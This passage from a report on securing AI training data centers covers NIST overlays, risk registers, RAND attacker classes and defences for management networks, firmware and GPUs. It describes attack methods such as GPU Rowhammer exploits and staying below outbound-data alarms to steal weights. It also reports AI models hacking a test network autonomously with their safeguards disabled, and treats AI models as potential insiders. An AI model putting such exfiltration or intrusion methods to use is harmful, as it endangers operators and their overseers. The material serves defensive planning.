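*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is the most direct comparison of these frameworks with AI sites. It surveys widely used standards, including the CSF, SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices. It also covers SP 800-171, which protects sensitive government information held by contractors, and SOC 2, a type of audit report. For each standard, it examines the assumptions about how the network is laid out, where security devices can enforce rules and what staff can monitor. It then examines where those assumptions fail in a data center that trains frontier models.

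Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still work there. Operators therefore either treat the site as an ordinary data center or invent their own controls, which outsiders cannot assess consistently. The table lists the six gaps the paper found, each with the closest control in SP 800-53.

| Gap | Why existing standards fall short | Closest control in SP 800-53 |
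|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | Defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving, but most training traffic stays inside | SC-7, boundary protection |
| Management systems | An intruder who controls firmware updates, job scheduling or the small processors used to manage servers remotely can spread through the whole cluster | AC-6, least privilege |
| Hardware, firmware and suppliers | The operator has to trust firmware in many devices, and with so few vendors it has little bargaining power | SR-11, component authenticity |
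| Checkpoints | A checkpoint is needed to restart a run, but it is also a portable copy of the model | SC-28, protection of information at rest |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a run to investigate wastes expensive computing time | IR-4, incident handling |
| Physical access and emanations | Electrical and radio signals from equipment can reveal secrets, but few standards outside classified work deal with them adequately | PE-19, information leakage |

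The catalogue has a control that roughly matches each gap, but each gap needs a different remedy. SC-28 works well enough once the operator classes checkpoints as its most sensitive data. PE-19 is in none of the three baselines, so even an operator that starts from the high baseline has to add it. SC-7 is the hardest to apply because the usual way of meeting it does not work on an accelerator network.

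The analysis covers only training sites with one owner and one tenant. A site that is shared or that answers requests from the public has these six problems and others, such as keeping tenants apart. The foundation also compared standards with a general type of site, so the analysis doesn't measure how well real operators protect themselves.

### NIST's draft for AI data centers

SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, grew out of NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024; SP 800-223) divides a supercomputer into four zones for computing, data storage, access and management, and analyses the threats to them. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) then drafted the matching controls in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234), which starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls to supercomputers. NIST's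 *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* dates the overlay's final version to 4 May 2026.

SP 800-239 repeats only the first of these steps for AI. It keeps the four zones and analyses how AI sites differ from supercomputers. For example, the access zone includes a gateway that receives requests from users and applications, sends them to the right servers and can filter inputs and outputs. The draft describes threats and recommends measures in general terms (covered in a later section), but it has no list of controls that an auditor could check. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for such guidelines.

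The draft leaves out the site, the building, operational technology, suppliers and staff, but separate work on these subjects has at least begun. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), which announces a workshop on 22 and 23 July, covers all of them. The agenda includes sessions on facilities and suppliers and a talk by Tomlinson called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework".

NIST published SP 800-239 four days after the workshop and took comments until 25 September. No revised version seems to have appeared since, nor a companion draft on the excluded parts. Besides the new AI risk framework, NIST issued *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) in November, a draft update of its catalogue of attacks on AI models. Neither covers the building or the cooling, so for now an operator has to use SP 800-82 and the building standards for those.

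The draft of SP 800-239 is voluntary, but it may become mandatory for some organizations. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that SP 800-53 became a requirement for many federal suppliers through procurement rules and FedRAMP, and that SP 800-239 could follow the same route. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but gives operators more of the work. That would be a problem for an operator that rents out bare machines, because it usually cannot see its tenants' users or their requests, let alone log them.

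### How to write an overlay

An operator does not have to wait for NIST to finish. In the outline for its predictive AI overlay, NIST (2026) describes a method that also works for a data center, with some additions:

1. Describe the system. The operator draws a boundary around it, names the owner of each part and states what the system is for. A training cluster and a public inference service need separate overlays even if they share a building.
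2. Choose a baseline. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, while the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high one. High is the better choice for a site with valuable unpublished weights. Moderate may be enough for a site that runs only published models and could tolerate an outage.
3. List what could go wrong and match each item to controls. NIST uses its catalogue of attacks on AI models for this. An operator also has to add losses that start elsewhere, such as a stolen administrator password or a failed pump. It should note which edition of the catalogue it used, since Hamin's draft will eventually replace the 2025 edition on which NIST based its outline.
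4. Sort the controls. Many will work unchanged. Others need a number or an explanation. For example, PE-15 requires master shutoff valves or isolation valves to limit water damage. In a liquid-cooled hall a master valve would stop the leak and the cooling together, so the overlay should call for isolation valves at each rack or row.
5. Write a compensating control wherever the original cannot work. This is a different safeguard that gives comparable protection.
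6. Test the result and have a named manager accept the residual risk. The operator should repeat this whenever it installs a new generation of hardware.

For each control, NIST's template records whether the baseline includes it, which stages of a model's life it applies to, what it assumes, how the overlay changes it and which attacks it addresses.

Operators should review NIST's sample entries before copying them. One entry adapts SC-7(10), a control enhancement for preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). NIST applies it once a model is in use, and assumes that theft may do less harm during training because ordinary IT measures may prevent it. That assumption is reasonable for the outline's two cases, predicting machine failures and screening job applicants, but not for a frontier training site, where every recent checkpoint is a nearly finished copy of a very expensive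 model.

### Boundary protection on an accelerator network

SC-7 requires an operator to monitor and control traffic at the outer edge of a system and at key points inside it. CSF Tools' *SC*, part of an online index of the catalogue, lists it in all three ordinary baselines and all three for OT, so an operator that starts from any of them must address it. In an office, a firewall between departments controls internal traffic by examining each packet of data and dropping those that break its rules.

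An accelerator network carries too much traffic for firewalls to inspect. AFL Hyperscale's *Architecting AI at Scale* (2026), a paper from a cabling supplier, lists 400 gigabits per second as a common port speed in training networks, with 800 now emerging. If each of the 110,592 GPUs in NVIDIA's example site had one 400-gigabit port, together they could send about 44,000 terabits per second. Inspecting all of that traffic would require about 44,000 firewalls, each able to handle a terabit per second. Training also needs a network that loses no packets and delays none for long.

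Security software on the servers does not help much either, because the network cards write directly into the memory of other machines and largely bypass the operating system where that software runs. Even perfect inspection would have trouble recognising a theft, because normal work sends weights and corrections to them across this network all day.

A training cluster sends far less data out of the building than it moves inside. The operator can therefore leave the internal traffic alone, isolate the network that carries it, and closely control the few exits. Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the bandwidth of these exits at high-security sites. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second but 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, which would give staff time to notice and stop it.

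The entry below follows NIST's template, with added rows for monitoring, testing and residual risk. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Overlay entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SC-7, boundary protection, with SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration |
| In the high baseline? | SC-7 yes; SC-7(10) no, so the overlay adds it |
| Stage | Training |
| Assumptions | One tenant; the accelerator network carries only training traffic |
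| Part that cannot work | Firewall inspection of traffic between accelerators |
| Compensating control | The accelerator network has no direct route to outside networks. Its switches reject unknown devices and allow traffic only between machines assigned to the same job. All outbound data passes through two gateways that allow only approved destinations. Hardware limits their combined speed to 100 megabits per second, and two people must approve any increase. |
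| Monitoring | Staff compare traffic totals from the switches with the job schedule. An alarm sounds when outbound data reaches 50 gigabytes in a day. |
| Test | Twice a year, a team tries to send a large dummy file out through every network, including the management network |
| Attacks addressed | Theft of weights and checkpoints over the network |
| Residual risk | A thief could carry out a drive, or stay just below the alarm and take the model in about 20 days |

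A thief working at full speed would set off this alarm after a little over an hour, having taken about 5% of the model. Slow theft is a more serious weakness, which the operator could reduce by adding a second alarm based on the total over a month.

The entry would need changes at many sites. An operator that sends checkpoints to a second building needs a much faster, encrypted link with its own entry. An inference service needs a higher limit, because answers to users leave through the gateways. If several tenants share the cluster, the switches also have to keep each tenant's traffic separate, and the operator has to prove to all of them that the separation works.

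### A new standard or more overlays

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich propose a security standard specifically for AI data centers in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The standard would begin with current best practice and later add levels strong enough to resist the most capable states. NIST's Computer Security Division would write it with other agencies and industry. Governments could refer to it in procurement and export rules, and companies could use it to prove their security to investors, insurers and customers.

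The best reason for a common standard is that it would let customers compare sites. If every operator writes its own overlay, a customer has to read each one and judge whether the compensating controls are adequate. Two sites could both claim to follow the high baseline with an AI overlay even if one set its outbound limit a thousand times higher than the other. A single standard could also cover the parts that SP 800-239 leaves out, so that facilities and cybersecurity staff would work from the same document.

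IAPS also argues that security is cheaper to design in at the start than to add later, and that companies are building now. But this means companies that wait for a standard before designing their security will pay more. NIST took 27 months to go from its final analysis of supercomputers to the final overlay. If it finished SP 800-239 at the start of 2027 and kept to that pace, the matching overlay would arrive in spring 2029. NIST may go faster this time, since it can reuse much of the earlier work, but a complete new standard that also covered buildings and suppliers would probably take at least as long.

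Overlays are available sooner and keep what already works. Auditors know SP 800-53, and an operator that sells to the government probably has much of the evidence already. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends overlays as the main route to standardisation and intends its short-term advice to serve until a standard for AI data centers exists. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a map of threats across six layers, from hardware to geopolitics, and also recommends using existing research and standards for the technical requirements.

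People working on the strictest level of protection for AI systems have also chosen the overlay format. At the July workshop, NIST scheduled a talk on an overlay for SL5, the top level of a scale that a later section explains. Another talk dealt with an overlay on ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information. Large AI sites also use general frameworks. Tom Green of the University of Bristol was due to speak about adopting a British government framework for an AI supercomputer.

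RAND, a research organisation, reports doubts about leaving security to the industry, but it also warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. The tiered standard that IAPS proposes would reduce this problem if governments required the top level only for the few sites that need it.

The two approaches are compatible, and the better plan is probably to start with an overlay and develop it into a standard. NIST or an industry group could publish one shared overlay for training clusters, let operators try it, and build the standard from the entries that work in practice. The hardest entries to agree on will be numbers such as the outbound speed limit, because nobody has published enough experience to show which values are safe and affordable. An operator building today can write its own overlay using SP 800-53's control numbers, which will make it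 easier to compare with whatever NIST eventually issues.

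## Assessing the risks of a site

An operator needs to know what could go wrong at its site before it can choose and adapt controls. It identifies these risks through a risk assessment and records them in a risk register, which lists each loss scenario with its likelihood, consequence, treatment and owner. The same procedure covers both burst pipes and espionage, but the estimates for espionage are much less reliable.

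### The procedure

The operator starts by listing the assets it could lose, including accelerators, transformers, model weights, checkpoints, customers' data and administrators' login keys. The list needs to show where each asset is kept, because copies spread. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the strictest level of AI security, noted in her talk *Security* (2025) that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops. She also warned about the theft of training methods, which may amount to a few lines of code. A limit on outbound data would slow the theft of a terabyte of weights but would not protect a secret that short.

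The next step is to list what might fail and who might attack. Failures can come from equipment, software, suppliers, weather and staff mistakes. Attackers include criminals, insiders and states, and Thiergart would add the AI models themselves, which she regards as a new kind of insider. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that states were behind about three quarters of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which covers a lecture by the centre's head, Richard Horne. The figure includes only incidents that reached a national agency, so states' share of all attacks is probably lower.

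Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that an intruder may want to slow an AI system down or make its answers less accurate instead of stealing something. They sort the places to attack into models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware, which makes a useful checklist. Models are easy to overlook because a model file looks like harmless data. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public model library, and loading one could run an attacker's code.

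The operator then writes loss scenarios, each of which connects a cause to an asset and a loss. One scenario might be, "An intruder steals an administrator's password, reaches the storage through the management network and copies the weights over three weeks." This shows several points where a control could stop the theft, whereas an entry such as "cyberattack" is too vague to estimate.

For each scenario, the operator estimates the chance of it happening in a year and the cost if it does. Many companies instead use a colored grid, with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. A grid is quick to fill in, but two scenarios can fall in the same box even when one would cost a hundred times as much as the other, a difference that dollar estimates would show.

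The operator can treat a risk in four ways: reduce it with a control, avoid it by giving up the activity, transfer it through insurance or a contract, or accept it. The operator then names a person to own the risk, with the authority and budget to carry out the treatment. In a shared building, this person may work for the tenant. Finally, the operator sets a date to review the entry, and brings the date forward if it installs new hardware, takes on a new tenant or has an incident.

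### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes attackers more precisely than "a state" or "a criminal". It defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop most attacks by the matching class and by weaker ones.

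| Level | Attacker it can probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and infrastructure |
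| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

The scale measures protection against the theft of model weights, so a site could reach SL4 and still lose a week of work to a failed pump. The level also depends on every place that holds a copy of the weights, so guarding a data center well helps little if the same weights are on a laptop elsewhere. A later section covers the standards for reaching SL3 to SL5.

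Developers do not publish their security levels, so public estimates come from outsiders. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun some work on SL4, and that others were much further behind. A 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither data centers nor developers could keep a state from stealing model weights. IAPS likewise judged that data centers now being built were not on track to resist advanced states.

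None of these estimates comes from a published audit. Thiergart called hers a personal assessment, and it is now 19 months old, so security may have improved since. But in all of the estimates, leading developers were at least one level, and probably two, below what would stop a state. If that is still true, the chance of a theft depends mainly on whether a capable state decides to try.

### How AI has changed the threat

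RAND assumes in its classes that a stronger attack needs more people and money, but AI is weakening that link. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The paper reports how well OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The institute had included no deliberate way into the network and had given it stronger defences than earlier ones.

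GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

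The speed of the change matters as much as the result. In April, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts in the AI Security Institute's tests.

Several conditions favored the models in the Zero Energy test. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows that a model can find a way through a hardened network, but not whether staff watching for intruders would have caught it.

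Even so, $168 is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur. To repeat the attack today, an amateur would still need a capable model without working safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are one source. They trailed the best models by six to ten months in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, and by less in early 2026. The institute cautioned that these past lags may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the latest jumps. An operator should still expect them to do so within the life of its building, and probably before its next hardware upgrade.

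Criminals are already using weaker tools. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which the NCSC published on 24 November 2026, reports on attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026) gives the details in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC had seen a marked rise since September, as attackers combined software meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agents exploited familiar kinds of weakness, but searched for them faster and more thoroughly than people do. In minutes, they could find a forgotten login key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, at least for now, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

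Given these findings, any scenario that starts with a known weakness, such as an unpatched server or an old password on the management network, should be rated more likely than it was a year ago. Cyber entries in the register also need a review every few months, because an estimate made in April would have missed what the models could do by November. A yearly review is still enough for most pumps and transformers.

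### Looking for unsafe decisions

Engineers can use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to look for control actions that would be unsafe. A control action is any command that a person or a machine gives to change how the system behaves. STPA can help find losses that happen while every part works as intended, which engineers miss when they search for risks by asking which part might break, as they often do.

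The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen, for example because a sensor gave a wrong reading or a manager believed a forged message.

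The previous section's overlay limits the speed of outbound data, and two people must approve any increase, such as one needed to send a checkpoint to a second site. As an example, the table applies the four questions to their decision.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Fire threatens the storage room, nobody raises the limit, and the newest checkpoint burns |
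| Someone takes it when it does harm | The two managers approve a request that a thief forged |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | They raise the limit before staff have switched on encryption |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | They forget to lower the limit after the copy has finished |

The gateway works correctly in all four cases, so a list of broken parts would include none of them. The answers also suggest inexpensive remedies. Approvers could confirm each request by phone, and any increase could be limited to one destination and one hour.

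Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a trial of STPA on a data center that had to withstand a state. Steve Comer works at RAND, and William Young is a consultant. Their team wrote down the steps that the data center had to perform, along with a generic layout, and cut every step and feature it could do without. It then defined how each controller should behave and what limits it needed, and repeated the process. The team ended up with five design decisions:

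- The site does work that can wait, and runs intermittently.
- Its software is fixed, and it has no network connection.
- The design is custom-made for one purpose.
- Staff restrict what may physically enter.
- Very few people work on site.

Comer and Young report that the method let executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside", which challenges the overlay approach. They needed subject experts to get accurate results, and a facilitator because they departed a good deal from the standard method.

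This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from the people who ran the trial and they did not compare the risks they found with those an ordinary assessment of the same site would have found. The five decisions also suit few businesses. For example, a company that sells the public access to an AI model cannot disconnect its network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design with similar constraints, including fixed software and limited connections, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

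A commercial operator can still use STPA on a few systems where one bad command would do serious damage, such as data exports, cooling controls and emergency shutdown. For the rest of the site, listing the parts that might break is quicker and probably good enough.

### A register for an invented site

Suppose a site has 50,000 accelerators in four halls. One developer rents them all to train models and keeps its unpublished weights there. At $3 per accelerator-hour, an idle day costs 50,000 × 24 × $3, or $3.6 million. The expected yearly loss from a scenario is its cost multiplied by its chance of happening in a year. A three-day cooling outage would cost $10.8 million, so a 20% chance of one gives an expected loss of about $2.2 million a year.

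The register below applies this method to six scenarios. All the probabilities are assumptions, as is the value of the weights.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Treatment | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling failure stops the site for three days | 20% | $10.8 million | $2.2 million | Reduce: spare pumps on separate controllers | Head of facilities | December 2027 |
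| Grid failure stops the accelerators for six hours, including the restart | 50% | $0.9 million | $0.45 million | Accept | Site director | December 2027 |
| Defective chip corrupts five days of training before anyone notices | 10% | $18 million | $1.8 million | Reduce: regular test calculations | Head of computing | June 2027 |
| Intruder tampers with training software, and the developer discards a month of work | 1% | $108 million | $1.1 million | Reduce: allow only signed software | Developer's head of engineering | March 2027 |
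| Fire or armed attack destroys one hall | 0.1% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 million | Transfer: insurance | Finance director | At policy renewal |
| Thief copies the weights | 0.1% to 5% | $5 billion | $5 million to $250 million | Reduce: outbound limit, fewer copies, stricter access | Developer's head of security | March 2027 |

The $3 rate is a rental price, which can differ from the true cost of lost time. A developer racing to release a model may lose far more than the rent, while one that can catch up the next month may lose less. Who bears the loss depends on the contract. If the developer owes no rent during an outage, the operator loses that income and the developer loses the time.

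Some entries depend heavily on location. Losing a hall would cost about $1.2 billion in hardware, based on Epoch AI's average and NVIDIA's rack power from the first section, plus a year of lost computing. A 0.1% chance of that loss might be a reasonable estimate in Ohio but not in the Gulf, where Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The finance director should also check the property insurance policy, because such policies commonly exclude acts of war.

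For the cooling outage, an operator can make a decision almost directly from the register. If spare pumps cost $1 million a year and cut the chance of an outage from 20% to 5%, the expected loss falls by about $1.6 million and the pumps are worth buying. An error in the estimate would not matter much, since the pumps would still pay for themselves if the original chance were 15%.

### Deciding without a reliable estimate

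The expected loss from theft of the weights is hard to estimate because the probability is so uncertain. It is about twice the expected annual loss from the cooling outage if the chance of theft is 0.1% a year, and more than a hundred times as large if the chance is 5%. A manager could pick 1% and record an expected loss of $50 million a year, but that figure would look far more certain than it is.

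More analysis would probably not narrow the range much. Pumps fail often enough for operators to count the failures, but few thefts of weights are publicly known, and companies can keep break-ins secret. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023. Thieves also respond to defences. In the lecture, Horne called cyberattacks an "ongoing contest between capable adversaries". AI progress would make even a good record of past thefts a poor guide. The NCSC introduced its December response to that progress, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by warning that it "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

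The operator can still decide whether to buy a control by working out how likely theft must be for the control to be worth its price. Suppose a package of controls costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of theft. It would save $2.5 million a year if the original chance is 0.1%, and $125 million if it is 5%. The package breaks even at 0.8%, or about one theft in 125 years. Managers then only have to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.8%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. It is hard to argue that the chance is below 0.8% for a leading developer whose defences would not stop a state. A control that costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk is worth buying anywhere in the range from 0.1% to 5%.

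Managers can also compare the cost of each possible mistake. If they buy the $20 million package and the chance was only 0.1%, they waste $17.5 million a year. If they refuse it and the chance was 5%, they give up $105 million a year. This comparison favors buying, but anyone can change the result by choosing a higher upper limit for the chance, so managers need to justify the limits in writing.

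Expected losses also don't show whether a company could survive the worst case. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $5 billion theft has the same expected cost as a certain annual bill of $5 million, but a company that could easily pay the bill might not survive the theft. Over ten years, a 0.1% yearly chance becomes about a 1% chance of at least one such loss, and a 5% yearly chance becomes about 40%. Directors can decide how much risk of ruin they will tolerate over a decade and reject any plan that exceeds it.

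An operator can use RAND's scale to set a goal without estimating a probability. It names the strongest attacker it intends to stop, builds defences to match, and hires a team with comparable resources to attack the site. The result is evidence of whether the defences meet the goal, whereas nobody can observe a 1% chance. The scale does not show whether the protection is worth its price, so the operator still needs the break-even calculation to choose a level.

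All these methods count only the operator's own losses, not the harm a stolen model could do to other people. A government or a large customer may therefore reasonably ask for more protection than the operator's own figures justify.

For a risk this uncertain, the register should record the range of estimates, the reasons for both ends, and the evidence that would change it. For example, if a test team copies a large dummy file out of the site unnoticed, the risk's owner should discard the low end of the range that day rather than wait for the March review.

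## Protecting the computing environment

Most of the ways an attacker could reach the model weights involve the site's computers, which Guo and Tomlinson divide into four zones. These zones are a practical way to order the work because an attacker gains something different in each.

| Zone | What it contains | What an attacker gains | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login servers, the gateway for requests to models, machines that move data in and out | Someone else's account, use of the model, a way out for stolen data | Strong login checks, logs, limits on outbound data |
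| Management | Job scheduling, monitoring, user identities, the network for controlling servers | Control of every server at once | A separate network, few administrators, signed firmware |
| Computing | Accelerators and the networks between them | Weights and customers' data while in use, or a chance to spoil a training run | Isolation between tenants, memory clearing, confidential computing |
| Storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished models | A complete copy of the model, or a chance to alter it | Encryption, separately held keys, narrow permissions |

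An intruder who enters one zone will usually try to reach the others. Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend "zero trust", which means every user, device and program must prove its identity and permissions for each request, even from inside the building. They count AI agents with access as insiders, along with employees and contractors.

### The access zone

Some attacks on the access zone look like normal use. In a distillation attack, someone with an ordinary account sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. No single question is suspicious, so Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests and answers together and using AI to screen prompts before the model sees them. Staff can then look for patterns, such as hundreds of accounts working through the same list of topics.

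Permission rules are harder to apply to AI models than to ordinary software. A banking program can check whether a customer may open a particular account, but a prompt is free text and may ask for almost anything. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval for actions with serious consequences, such as deploying a new model.

### The management network

Each server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators switch the machine on or off, change its start-up settings and install firmware (the software built into a device). It works independently of the operating system, so security software on the server may not detect what it does. If four GPUs share a server, NVIDIA's example site has 27,648 servers and at least as many BMCs. Someone who controlled them all could shut down the site or install altered firmware across it. Guo and Tomlinson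 list known weaknesses in BMCs, including leaked login details, insecure interfaces that allow full remote access, and ways to get from the BMC into the server.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier 0", the group of systems that control all the others. In practice, an operator could apply these rules:

- The BMCs have their own network, which nobody can reach from the internet, the offices or a tenant's machine.
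- Administrators enter through a few locked-down computers, using a physical security key.
- Each BMC can communicate with the management servers but not with other BMCs.
- Each BMC has its own password, and staff change it after repairs and between tenants.
- Any command that affects more than one rack needs a second person's approval.

These rules also slow down staff who have to restart machines during an outage, so the operator needs an emergency procedure and should practise it.

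### Firmware and secure boot

Malicious firmware is hard to remove. UEFI is the firmware that starts a server's hardware and then loads the operating system. If an attacker hides code in the chip that stores UEFI, the code can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the drives. Guo and Tomlinson consider this attack feasible for someone who breaks into a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) or rents a bare-metal server. Operators that rent out bare-metal servers should therefore check or rewrite the firmware between tenants.

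Secure boot is the main defence. It starts from a hardware root of trust, a component whose first instructions nobody can change after manufacture. This component checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way.

NVIDIA has published little about how its accelerators check their firmware at start-up, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the H100's sequence in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. On boards with a separate security chip, both that chip and permanent code inside the GPU check the firmware of the GPU's start-up processor. The start-up processor then checks the firmware of the processor that manages the GPU.

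A valid signature shows who issued the firmware, but the firmware may still have bugs. An attacker might install an old, properly signed version with a known flaw, so the operator also has to record which version each device should run and check devices against that record. Secure boot may not detect a chip that someone altered before delivery. That risk falls under supplier management.

### Internal traffic

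The sample overlay isolates the accelerator network, whose traffic is too heavy for firewalls. That isolation depends on the software that configures the switches. The Foundation for American Innovation counts this software among the management systems, and it needs the same protection as the BMCs. Otherwise an intruder could change its settings and add a machine to someone else's computing job.

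Staff can learn a lot without reading the traffic. Guo and Tomlinson suggest monitoring the patterns of communication between programs. Training repeats the same exchanges at every step, so a machine that contacts an unfamiliar one should stand out.

Newer NVIDIA servers can also encrypt the traffic between their GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11–18% on four B200 GPUs and made very short messages take about four times as long. The encryption protects against eavesdropping but not against a malicious program inside the job, which already has the keys.

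### Memory that tenants share

Idle accelerators are expensive, so cloud providers may split one between several customers or assign it to them in turn. If nobody clears its memory between jobs, the next customer may find the previous customer's data there. The operator should overwrite the memory and reset the accelerator before reassigning it. Staff can test this by writing a known pattern to memory from one customer account, then searching for it from another after the accelerator is reassigned.

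A tenant can also attack others that share its GPU. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) showed it on a GPU and used it to make AI models less accurate.

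In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same effect to steal data. A GPU's page tables record where each program's data is in memory. The team flipped a bit in the attacking program's own entry so that the entry pointed to another page table. The program could then rewrite these records to read or change anything in the GPU's memory. It copied other programs' encryption keys and model weights, and cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by altering one instruction in a software library. It also took control of the host server.

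This attack required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two flipped bits. It can slow this kind of GPU by up to 10%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on, but that no longer stops the attack completely. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) describes a way to access the rows next to the target much more often. This method caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the 2025 attack, enough for two or three to land in the same group of bits. With ECC on, it caused about one crash an hour on an A6000, a workstation GPU. After four days of preparation, it could also take control of the host.

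These attacks worked on workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. *GPUThor* found no bit flips on the GPUs it tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type in most large training systems. An operator with only such GPUs can rate the risk low for now and review it when researchers publish new attacks. An operator that rents out GDDR6 GPUs should keep ECC on and avoid sharing a GPU between tenants who don't trust each other. It should also watch for a jump in corrected errors, but the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and three flips in one group may go unrecorded.

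### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects data on drives and cables. A computer has to decrypt the data to use it, and at that point anyone who administers the machine can usually read it. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep administrators out even then. It is most useful to a developer whose model runs on another company's machines. On an NVIDIA H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the process works roughly like this:

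1. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts. Only the processor has the key, so the server's own operating system and its administrators cannot read that memory.
2. The GPU starts through secure boot and raises a firewall around its protected memory and most of its controls. When Gu and colleagues scanned the controls from outside, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do.
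3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they exchange.
4. The GPU identifies itself, a step called attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory. The GPU combines this secret with fingerprints of its firmware to create a signing key, then signs a report on its firmware and settings.
5. A checking program confirms that NVIDIA issued the GPU's certificates and has not revoked them. It also compares the fingerprints with the values NVIDIA publishes. The main processor provides a similar report on the virtual machine.
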